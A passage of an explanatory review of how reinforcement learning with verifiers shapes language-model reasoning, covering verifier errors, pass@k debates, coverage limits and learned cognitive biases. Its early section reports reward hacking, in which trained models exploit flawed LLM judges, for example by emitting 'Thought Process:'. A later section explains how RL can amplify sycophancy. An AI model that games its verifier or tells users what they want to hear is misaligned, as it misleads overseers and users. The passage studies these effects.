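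The models were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights, and learned little in either version of the experiment. Training improved the main model by less than 3 points on new tasks of the same kind. A loss of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of that gain, so the result doesn't show that weak tests would be harmless in a longer run that taught the model more.

### Which mistakes a model can learn to exploit

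The studies seem to disagree about whether an imperfect verifier matters. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the type of mistake the verifier makes explains most of the disagreement. The most important factor is whether the model can find and repeat a behaviour that triggers the mistake, and the rate of mistakes matters less.

"Python" and the list of trains each earn undeserved reward on many problems, so a model can reuse what it learns from one on the next. A gap in the tests for a sorting program doesn't help it earn reward for writing a calendar. A model can't learn random mistakes at all. Wrong answer keys fall between these cases. Gupta and Joshi report that when the keys contained a model's own wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with one key in ten wrong and by 9.8 points with every key wrong. But if whoever wrote the keys always divided by x, the mistakes would follow a simple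 rule that a model could learn.

Most natural examples of collapse involve language models as judges. In one study, a judge tended to accept any answer that began like reasoning, and 94 percent of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly to empty answers.

The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. These models can improve for reasons unrelated to the verifier. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. The Qwen model may have seen the problems before, since it could often complete them from the first 60 percent of the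 text.

Repairing a verifier, like repairing KataGo, can leave it open to new attacks. In one study, researchers found short pieces of text that fooled judges, then trained the judges to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But when the researchers searched again, they found new text that fooled the repaired judges between about 9 and 31 percent of the time.

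## Errors shared by every attempt

Even a perfect verifier can't correct an error that appears in every attempt. Suppose a model has to count the solutions of 9x = x³ and divides by x in all eight of its attempts. Each time, it misses x = 0, answers two instead of three, and scores 0. Every advantage is then 0, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

KataGo misjudged rings because they seldom came up in training, whereas this error could persist even if the problem came up in every round and the model lost the whole reward each time. In the formula for pressure, p0 − p1 could be as large as 1, but f(1 − f) is zero because f is 1.

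### Waiting for a first success

Groups in which every attempt fails are common on hard problems. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had a model with 4 billion weights attempt each problem in DAPO-Math-17K, a widely used training set, 32 times. The model found a right answer at least once for fewer than half of the problems. Many developers discard problems that the model never solves, to save computing.

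Training can still correct an error that appears in nearly every attempt, as long as an occasional attempt avoids it. If one attempt in a thousand is right, an occasional group of eight will contain a success. GRPO gives that lone success an advantage of about +2.65, more than four times what each success gets when six of the eight are right. Qu and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a model on a single hard problem. The reward often stayed at zero until one attempt succeeded by luck, after which the model learned to solve the problem fairly quickly.

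The team tried two ways to get that first success sooner by making attempts more random. One rewarded the model for less predictable text, and the other allowed larger updates towards unlikely successes. Neither made noticeably more of the hard problems solvable than ordinary training did, and in both cases the model's choice of words became more and more random. There are so many possible wrong solutions that extra variety rarely includes the right one.

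### Ability or reliability

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new reasoning ability or only makes it use existing ability more reliably. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, which depends on the fraction p of single attempts that succeed:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent but a pass@256 of 92 percent. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably the model solves a problem, while pass@k at a large k roughly measures whether it can solve the problem at all.

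Training can raise a model's pass@1, its success rate on a single attempt, while lowering its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent, and after training it solves A in 90 percent and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 percent, but its average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 percent.

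Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in several families of models. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the original models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL helps a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but doesn't teach it new ones, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did widen that range.

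Wen and colleagues counted only soundly reasoned answers, and their results suggest that lucky guesses explain part of this. Yue and colleagues had checked by hand the reasoning on 25 grade-school problems, each of which their original model had solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. For 24 of these, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. On AIME they had only seven such problems to check, too few to show whether the model's correct answers to hard mathematics problems also came from sound reasoning.

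### The coverage wall

*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin, Park and colleagues, 2025) examines which problems a small model gets better at when trained with GRPO. Before and after training, Qin and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each problem at many *temperatures* (settings that control how random the choice of words is). On the training problems, the largest gains, about 45 percentage points, were on those the model already solved 40 percent of the time. Training made only two previously unsolved problems in their training sample solvable, and none in the test set. They call this limit the *coverage wall*.

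A language model classified the mistakes in solutions that had the right plan. Training greatly reduced errors in elementary mathematics and basic logic, but it hardly reduced errors in high-school mathematics. A plausible reason is that the model being trained got the elementary steps right in many of its attempts, so training could reinforce them, but it may not have known the more advanced facts.

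To find out when RL can expand the range of problems a network can solve, the team built an artificial task. The network had to work out a series of actions from indirect clues, then apply them to a starting state using a table it had memorised. In pretraining, an extra token usually indicated the right action, but afterwards it was no longer dependable. RL again mostly improved the network's reliability. It expanded the range of solvable problems much more when the team removed the misleading token, reduced the number of possible actions, or supplied four times as much RL data. Even then the network didn't solve every problem, and finding a new solution by chance is easier in such a small artificial task than in real mathematics.

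The misleading token is a shortcut, so this experiment connects two kinds of flaw. A model can learn a shortcut in pretraining and use it in so many of its attempts that RL has few examples of the intended method to reinforce.

### Changes inside the network

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal activity during training. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks this activity into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They fitted one autoencoder to all stages of training so that each feature meant the same thing throughout.

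In a short training run, the features that grew were mostly about layout, such as paragraph breaks, mathematical symbols and the start of a new step. Correct answers in the required format rose from 5 to 17.5 percent of all answers, but correct answers in any format rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 percent. Boosting the same features in the original model, without any training, had about the same effect. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from putting answers in a format the verifier could parse.

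Longer training had a larger effect. When Du and colleagues continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy in any format rose from 0.300 to 0.408. This looks like a real but modest gain in reasoning. The error margins on their other results imply a test of about 120 problems, so the gain is about 13 more correct answers.

Another test used 29 grade-school problems that a second model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. Before RL, the model could solve each of the 29 problems within 64 attempts. But it was right in 23.5 percent of single attempts at these problems, so the result is weak evidence about problems on which every attempt fails.

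### The case that RL adds ability

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA reported that a long enough run of RL finds strategies that the original model can't reach even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA later acknowledged in *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* that the gains shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes got worse.

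A fall in pass@256 can also hide new abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a problem with a success rate of one in eight already has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100 percent. Further practice on it can't raise that number, but it makes the model's attempts more alike. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

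Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of others stopped being solvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on groups in which every attempt failed, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. The model could still learn from these failures, apparently because this version of RL scores a wrong answer as −1 and doesn't subtract the group's average. The model then becomes less likely to repeat what it just tried, which leaves more probability for everything else.

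The argument relies on a rough estimate. A model that solves a problem only once in 200 attempts on average may still solve it once in eight by luck. Its pass@256 on that problem, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is only 72 percent, so more practice could still raise it.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, separated what a model learns from how varied its attempts are. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised a small model's pass@1 from 10.3 to 19.8 percent but left pass@256 almost unchanged, at 61.4 percent compared with 61.6 before training. The team then generated text with the original model, but let the trained model choose the token at the roughly 4 percent of positions where the two preferred different ones. This hybrid recovered about 90 percent of the gain in pass@1, and its pass@256 was 67.5 percent.

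Some of the borrowed tokens started a check. In one solution, the trained version inserted "Wait" after a total and then checked whether it had counted anything twice. But when Zhang and colleagues made the original model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of place, its accuracy fell from 10 to 4.5 percent. The benefit came from checking at the right moment, much as checking that x isn't zero helps just before dividing by x but not after every line.

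The hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically clear, but its lead over the original could be chance. This shows that a trained model's own pass@256 can understate the value of what it learned, though Zhang and colleagues warn that the result doesn't prove that RL created new lines of reasoning.

### It depends on the starting point

A November 2026 experiment goes a long way towards reconciling the two sides. Anqi Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves every digit a place to the left, with the first digit going to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. The test problems required two to four operations in a row, using both kinds. Some models also saw worked examples of such combinations before RL. The reward required every intermediate step to be right, so luck played little part. The table gives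 the share of attempts that were right before and after RL:

| Taught before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| One operation, 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17% | 0.1 → 23% | 0.5 → 40% |
| Both operations | 0 → 0% | 0 → 48% | 0 → 0% |
| Both operations, 100 combinations | 6 → 45% | 55 → 98% | 5 → 31% |
| Both operations, 300 combinations | 75 → 99% | 96 → 99% | 19 → 87% |

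Three models that had learned both operations almost perfectly never combined them correctly in the tests before RL. RL then helped only Gemma, because Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were enough for RL to build on.

RL can add ability in a practical sense, by making a model reliably produce a combination it almost never produced before. RL needs at least a few successes to start from. Anqi Qu reads Yue and colleagues' results as cases where the model could already produce full solutions, so reliability was the main thing left for RL to improve.

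Other work suggests that practising skills in combination matters more than practising them separately. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), researchers left a third of the basic skills out of RL. Adding those skills back on their own did little for longer problems, but adding examples that combined them restored much of the lost performance. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on basic skills transfers only weakly to tasks that need a skill the model has never practised.

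Similarly, a model that divides by x in every attempt may be able to divide correctly and to answer that zero times anything is zero, yet never combine the two when solving an equation. Teaching it either skill again wouldn't help, but training it on a few solutions that check whether x is zero before dividing might.

Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion weights or fewer and far less RL than leading developers use, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about the limits of the largest models.

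### Flaws from the network's design

Every attempt comes from the same network, so a flaw in the network's design could affect all of them. In their survey of reasoning failures, Song and colleagues describe several flaws that researchers attribute to the architecture or the training objective.

One shared error is sensitivity to order. Most language models use *causal masking*, which means that the network can draw only on earlier tokens when it processes a token. If a prompt describes candidate A and then candidate B, the network can use A's description when processing B's, but not the reverse. When researchers gave models the same information in different orders, the answers changed. According to Song and colleagues, masking encourages such effects whatever the training text contains. Training with rewards can't remove the mask, because the mask isn't one of the weights, but it could teach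 a model to work around it, for example by writing out A's description again after B's.

Another shared error is *proactive interference*, in which older information gets in the way of newer information. For example, a model might read a medical record that updates a patient's blood pressure twenty times, then be asked for the latest reading. In tests of this kind of memory, old values disrupted language models much more than they disrupted people. One explanation involves *attention*, the part of the network that sets how much each earlier token contributes. The contributions must add up to a fixed total, so the older readings can reduce the latest one's share.

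The pretraining objective can also cause errors. Song and colleagues cite the view that predicting the next token favours completing familiar patterns, so a model keeps following a pattern after the situation has changed. Prediction also runs in only one direction. A sentence that names a composer and then her symphony trains the model to predict the symphony from the composer, but gives it no direct practice at predicting the composer from the symphony. A model can therefore learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other, although it can usually reverse the fact if the sentence is in the prompt.

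Song and colleagues cite studies from 2025 or earlier for these failures, so the studies don't show that the leading models of late 2026 still have them. The studies may also overstate how fixed the failures are. Song and colleagues list remedies that include writing out the reasoning and training on examples with deliberately added interference. If such training works, the design made the error likely but not inevitable.

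### Missing variation and fitness valleys

Like training, natural selection cannot remove an error that every member of a population shares. Mutation keeps producing new variants, but nearly all of them are small changes to an existing design.

A better design can also lie across a *fitness valley*, where every small step towards it lowers fitness at first. Suppose a sounder way of reasoning requires two changes to the brain, and the first change alone leaves people with 2 percent fewer surviving children. With an effective population of 21,000, Ne × s is 420, far above the drift barrier, so selection will almost always remove the first change before the second appears. If the first change were harmless enough to fall below the barrier, it might spread by chance, and the valley would be easier to cross.

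In his 2008 book *Kluge*, the psychologist Gary Marcus argues that the human mind is full of kluges, clumsy solutions that work surprisingly well. Evolution couldn't design a mind from scratch, so it added each part to whatever was already there, just as it left upright humans with a spine suited to walking on four legs. Marcus compares human memory unfavourably with a computer's, which stores each item at an address and can go straight to it. He thinks this "postal-code memory" would have been very useful to us, but that evolution never reached that design.

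Jason Collins accepts that evolution builds on earlier designs, but argues in *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* that Marcus is too quick to treat an error as proof of a kluge. The error might be an adaptation, like fleeing from a harmless rustle, a trade-off for doing something else well, or a habit that was useful before the environment changed. Collins says Marcus measures the mind against perfection and ignores what perfection would require. A perfect memory, for instance, would need space and take time to search.

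Forgetting may help learning. Collins describes a 1993 experiment in which Jeffrey Elman trained a neural network on grammar. The network failed to learn the basic rules when it had a large memory from the start. When Elman made it forget everything after a few words and then gradually extended its memory, it learned the rules and eventually did better than the unrestricted network.

Collins's criticism shows only that Marcus hasn't established which errors are kluges, or clumsy workarounds, so the mind may still have some. A better design could remove a kluge with little loss, but removing an error that comes from a trade-off would make something else worse.

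Collins suspects that Marcus applies the same standard to AI when he treats hallucinations as a failure, and asks whether any system that learns must be imperfect in some way. Kalai and colleagues' birthday example suggests that some gaps in knowledge are unavoidable, but that a model can still respond "I don't know" when it reaches one.

### Getting across the valley

RL can keep a model from learning a better method if that method works less well at first. Suppose a model's careful solutions to an equation succeed 20 percent of the time, because they are longer and the model often makes mistakes in them, while its careless ones succeed 30 percent of the time. Training will make the careful method rarer, even if practice would eventually have made it succeed every time.

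Unlike evolution, developers can redesign the network and train it again from the beginning, and the half-finished versions don't have to work. This is slow and expensive, though, and a Go program with a new type of network still lost to ring attacks.

Demonstrations are an easier way to get the first successes, as in Anqi Qu's experiment, and even part of a solution can be enough. In *POPE*, Qu and colleagues gave a model the opening of a human solution to some hard problems and told it to continue. The model then succeeded often enough for RL to work, and what it learned carried over to the same problems without the hint, so it solved about 10 percent more of the hard problems. The human solutions were much less useful when the model was trained to imitate them.

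Training on easier problems is less dependable. When the same team mixed easy problems with hard ones, the model improved faster on the hard ones at first but ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on the hard ones alone. Updates went mainly towards problems where the model was already earning reward.

Choosing problems at the edge of a model's ability seems to work better. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran three rounds of training on five models. In each round, they measured how many attempts the model needed to solve each problem, picked 20 that it solved very rarely or only just failed to solve in 256 attempts, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to them. They then ran RL on problems in a difficulty range chosen so that the model would solve some of them. Pass@256 rose by an average of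 9.8 points over the original models, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The method combines a teacher with staged difficulty, so the average doesn't show how much each contributed.

All of these methods except redesign need someone who can already solve the problem, or at least a model that sometimes can. A teacher who also divides by x without checking that x isn't zero will pass the habit on to the model.

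## Human biases that models learn from text

Language models learn human reasoning errors mainly from the text used in pretraining. Psychologists call systematic human errors *cognitive biases* and have standard tests for them, which researchers can also give to a model to see whether it makes the same mistakes. A model can learn these biases from text whether or not they ever helped our ancestors, as some may have.

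### When the wrong answer is the best prediction

In a famous problem, people read a description of Linda that makes her sound like an activist, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people pick the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. This mistake is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

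Suppose the training text contains this problem in two settings. On a forum where people post their answers, 80 percent of the replies are wrong. In textbooks that explain the rule, only 5 percent of the answers that follow are wrong. The table compares the average pretraining loss of three models in each setting (lower is better):

| Model | Loss on forum | Loss on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer 99% probability everywhere | 3.69 | 0.24 |
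| Gives the wrong answer 80% probability everywhere | 0.50 | 1.54 |
| Matches the people writing in each setting | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The model that reasons correctly everywhere predicts the text worst overall, because it assigns almost no probability to what forum users write. Pretraining favours the third model, which gives the biased answer on the forum and the correct one in the textbook. A pretrained model therefore learns both the error and its correction, along with cues for which to expect.

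How the model handles a new problem depends on which setting the problem resembles. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and its probabilities instead of written text. Jev answered the well-known conjunction problem correctly 500 times out of 500, but on an adapted version that also asked about an occupation and an activist group, it was wrong all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95 percent. Across 30 further scenarios, it was wrong 54 percent of the time. It always got eleven right and nine wrong, and in two others its accuracy switched between 0 and 100 percent with the order of the answers.

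This is what we would expect if Jev had learned the correction for the famous problem but not the general rule, though Imperatrice and colleagues note that they haven't shown that Jev memorised the problem. General-purpose models seem to do better. Five of them had error rates between 0 and 10 percent on 50 conjunction items in *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026).

A model may copy a bias even when warned that it is one. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 summaries of research on *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. In one summary, people were estimated to weigh losses 1.96 times as heavily as gains, in another 1.31 times and in a third 1.07 times. The models' choices between gambles reflected the degree of loss aversion in the summary they had read. However, the prompt told them to answer using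 only the information provided, which they could reasonably have taken as a request to choose as people do.

In another of their experiments, the models' behaviour is harder to justify. The models read that two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, and that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This shows only that people prefer more money, but the models still tended to favour Tenits. Both experiments put the human behaviour in the prompt, so they show that models readily copy people, not that pretraining taught them any particular bias.

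### Swapping the finetuning data

A finished model's biases could come from pretraining, from the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, or from chance. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated these sources by *cross-tuning*. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of the two sets of example instructions and answers that developers had used to fine-tune them. They repeated each combination of model and set three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples.

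The team measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. To test for *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, they asked the model how much to allocate for some purpose. In the second version, they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74 percent. The difference between the answers gave a score from −1 to 1, and a positive score meant that the model's answer had shifted in the same direction as people's answers do.

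Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in a 32-dimensional space and measured the distances between models. Models with different pretraining were on average 12 percent further apart than models with the same pretraining, while models fine-tuned on different data were only 4 percent further apart than models fine-tuned on the same data. Some scores also changed substantially from one random seed to another. Pretraining again mattered more than fine-tuning data in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

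Pretraining therefore had more influence than the fine-tuning data, but even 12 percent is a modest difference, and most of the variation between models came from other sources. Fine-tuning also had a large effect on whether a bias appeared at all. On one test of *belief bias* (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable), both pretrained models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most of the resulting versions were biased in the same direction as the original fine-tuned version of the same model. So the pretrained model seems to influence the direction of the bias that fine-tuning produces, even when it shows little bias beforehand.

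The experiment doesn't show that human errors in the text are responsible. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in their training text. Nobody trained a model on text with the biased reasoning removed, which would test this directly but would be very expensive.

Cho and Koshiyama found a much larger effect of later training. They asked models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, the probability that it would fail, then calculated:

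score = success estimate − (100 − failure estimate)

One study compared eleven pretrained models with the chat versions that developers had made from them. The chat version scored 6 to 16 points lower in all five Qwen pairs and 15 to 41 points higher in all four Llama pairs. Both models in each pair had the same pretraining, so later training must have caused the differences.

Cho and Koshiyama's score is the sum of a model's probability estimates for success and failure, minus 100. They interpret a positive score as optimism, but a model that gives success 80 percent and failure 30 percent gets the same score as one that gives success 30 percent and failure 80 percent. The score measures whether a model overrates whichever outcome it is asked about. This is still a reasoning flaw, since the two probabilities should add up to 100 percent. Later training can create or reduce it.

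The studies are compatible, because Itzhak and colleagues changed only the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, while the chat models had gone through everything their developers do after pretraining. Cho and Koshiyama also did not swap training methods between model families, so the same method might have pushed Qwen and Llama in different directions.

### The errors that faded

Some human-like errors became more common as models improved, then almost vanished. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, on what day was the cave half full? The answer is day 59, but many people say day 30.

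| | Tempting wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The smallest models rarely gave the tempting answer, mostly because they didn't understand the question. As models got better at predicting text, they gave it more often, eventually more often than people did. This may be because the researchers had set the models to choose the most probable word each time. With that setting, a model that assigns the tempting answer only a slightly higher probability than the right one will give the tempting answer every time.

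Writing out their reasoning explains part of the later models' improvement. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, its tempting but wrong answers fell from 80 to 29 percent, but its right answers rose only to 28 percent because it often made other mistakes. When they stopped ChatGPT-4 from writing any reasoning, it still got 88 percent right. OpenAI had changed too much between these models for the experiment to show which part of training removed the error.

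Later studies suggest that the improvement depends on the type of question. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on classic questions from psychology. On ten questions about beliefs, such as judging probabilities, Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. On six questions about preferences, such as choosing between gambles, newer models tended to answer more like humans. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer, which is inconsistent with standard economic theory, to one question, and Claude 3 Opus gave it to four.

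By November 2026, questions about base rates had become almost too easy to be a useful test. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave six model configurations problems like the breast cancer one, which most people get wrong. All six came close to perfect, including Qwen3-8B, a small model that wasn't using extended reasoning. Those problems set the numbers out clearly, but when a follow-up embedded the numbers in stories, Qwen3-8B's estimates were off by about 30 percentage points on average. Although the follow-up had only four problems per condition and ran the model through a different service, it suggests that the model could do the calculation but did not reliably recognise when to use it.

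### Does more thinking help?

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive judgement, which slower deliberation can correct. If a model's written reasoning works like deliberation, more of it should reduce bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, October 2026) tested this with 12,350 calls to seven models from four families, using 30 management scenarios covering six biases. The study capped the reasoning models' thinking at 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, and compared them with versions that don't reason first.

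Thinking didn't reliably reduce bias in any of the models. On a scale where 0 is no bias and 1 is the maximum, the reasoning models were on average 0.03 *more* biased than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The direction of the biases was more surprising. Positive scores in this table mean that the models moved the way people do:

| Bias | Average score | Statistically reliable? |
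|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | Yes |
| Framing (choosing differently when the same outcome sounds like a gain or a loss) | −0.34 | Yes |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | No |
| Confirmation (favouring evidence for what one already believes) | −0.14 | No |
| Escalation (continuing because of what one has already invested) | −0.07 | No |
| Availability (judging likelihood by how easily examples come to mind) | −0.04 | No |

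Only anchoring shifted the models' answers in the direction it shifts people's. Framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment had the opposite effect in all seven models. With just five scenarios per bias, though, only the framing reversal is statistically reliable. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-sounding answers may have made them overcorrect.

A reversed (negative) score for loss aversion isn't necessarily a flaw. Kraishan notes that a decision-maker who simply chose the option with the best average outcome would also get one on these questions. A negative score for framing still reflects a flaw, because it means the wording changes the answer when it shouldn't.

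The models also thought much less than the study allowed. At the highest limit, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 620 tokens and GPT-5.1 averaged 118. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 ignored the limits and used between about 1,100 and 1,600. The study therefore can't show what would happen if a model thought for 8,000 tokens. It also didn't include any of the strongest models of late 2026. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering looked promising because it reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but the average reduction was only 0.015 and could be chance.

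Other studies only partly disagree. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and found answers consistent with the bias 17.8 to 57.3 percent of the time. Kraishan reports that two reasoning models in that study resisted framing better than the other models did, but did no better on the remaining biases. The study's measure would count a reversal as resistance, so this fits Kraishan's own result.

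Newer models show less anchoring in some tests. Jhang gave models a randomly generated number before asking a factual question, then scored how far the number shifted their estimates. A score of 0 means the estimates did not move, and 1 means they moved as much as the number did. Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small scores. In a test of *hindsight bias*, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think they would have predicted it, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all moved slightly in the opposite direction.

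That doesn't show whether newer models would resist the anchors in Kraishan's scenarios. A model doesn't need to estimate the answer to a factual question if it already knows it, and in preliminary checks Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew many of the answers. An anchor can still have an effect when there is no fact to recall. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev to sentence a shoplifter after telling it the sum of two dice. The average sentence was 0.3 months longer when the sum was 9 than when it was 3, compared with about 2.5 months longer in a well-known study of human legal professionals.

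### What human ratings can add

Song and colleagues list three sources of cognitive bias in language models: the training text, the network's design, and training on ratings from biased people. The standard example of a flaw learned from ratings is *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear.

Suppose a user solves 2x² = x, gets x = 1/2, and asks whether that's right. One response agrees, and another points out that x = 0 is also a solution. Suppose also that raters who know algebra prefer the correction 90 percent of the time, while those who don't prefer the agreeable response 70 percent of the time. If half the raters know algebra, the correction is preferred in 60 percent of comparisons. If only a fifth do, it is preferred in 42 percent, and a reward model that accurately predicts the ratings will score the agreeable response higher.

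Reinforcement learning can then make the problem worse than it was among the raters. Pretraining pushes a model to match how often people do something, so if 58 percent of people would agree with the user, the best predictor agrees 58 percent of the time. But if agreeing earns more reward during reinforcement learning, training keeps making it more common, and the rate can approach 100 percent unless developers limit how far the model may change.

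This may help explain why, according to *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), models typically exaggerate human biases rather than just reflect them. The paper also warns of a loop in which biased output influences people's decisions and writing, which then become training data for the next model. Bini and colleagues suspect that human feedback made larger models' preferences more human-like, but they didn't test this.

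The reward model can also be biased, because developers usually build it from a pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built from Gemma and Llama differed in how highly they scored words about individual agency, like "choice", and words about community, like "neighbors". Training on more human comparisons, up to about 106,000, narrowed the gap. These are differences in values, not reasoning errors, but they show that human ratings don't completely erase what a reward model learned in pretraining.

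Cho and Koshiyama tested whether sycophancy could explain the inconsistent estimates by changing "a person" in each scenario to "you" or "your friend". This changed the results by less than 2 points in the two models they tested, so sycophancy probably wasn't the cause. But the scenarios never mentioned what the user believed, so a model could pass this check and still agree with a user's mistake, such as missing x = 0.

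### Why mathematics and code may leave these biases alone

Training does little to directly correct an error that rarely appears in a model's attempts or barely lowers its success rate. Anchoring rarely appears when a model solves an equation or fixes a program, because the model seldom has to guess a quantity from thin evidence. When anchoring does affect the model's rough first guess, the exact calculation that follows usually corrects the answer. Training also does little to directly correct sycophancy, as long as the problems don't include a user with a mistaken opinion.

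Base-rate problems and the bat-and-ball problem are different because they have right answers that a model can calculate. Practice in mathematics should therefore help with them, at least when the model recognises that it needs to calculate. This is consistent with these errors fading while anchoring persisted, although that pattern doesn't show that reinforcement learning (RL) was the cause.

Even on questions with right answers, reasoning doesn't seem to protect models from irrelevant information. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but the passage reduced their accuracy about as much as it did for models that can't reason before answering. The margins of error allow for a modest difference. If training problems rarely contain irrelevant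 material, models would get little practice ignoring it.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of reinforcement learning (RL), because it tracks one model, Olmo-3-7B, through every stage of training. The researchers asked the model for thousands of arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered "Monarch" 30 times out of 30. When they put the same question in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, it still answered "Monarch" in 93 percent of them. Preferences that survived this kind of rewording appeared on 9.8 percent of prompts after pretraining and 12.6 percent after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the final stage. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent over the same stages.

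Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) didn't remove the persistent preferences, most of which were already there after pretraining. But a preference such as always choosing the same butterfly isn't an error in reasoning about evidence, and a model could keep that preference while becoming less prone to anchoring.

A better experiment would start with one model that shows clear anchoring and train several copies with RL on mathematics and code alone. Other copies would get the same amount of training, but with rewards unrelated to whether their answers were right. The researchers would then test every copy on hundreds of new anchoring scenarios, written so that the model couldn't recall or calculate the answer. If anchoring fell consistently in the copies rewarded for right answers and not in the others, practice on checkable problems would have weakened a bias that those problems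 hardly ever penalise.

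## Reasoning on questions that cannot be checked

Researchers can test for anchoring by comparing a model's answers with and without an irrelevant number, but questions in philosophy, long-range strategy and the choice of research ideas often allow no such comparison. Nobody can look up which moral theory is right, and the results of a thirty-year plan arrive too late to train on. Training that rewards right answers therefore can't directly improve reasoning about these questions, and any improvement is a side effect of training on something else.

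### Philosophy as a side effect

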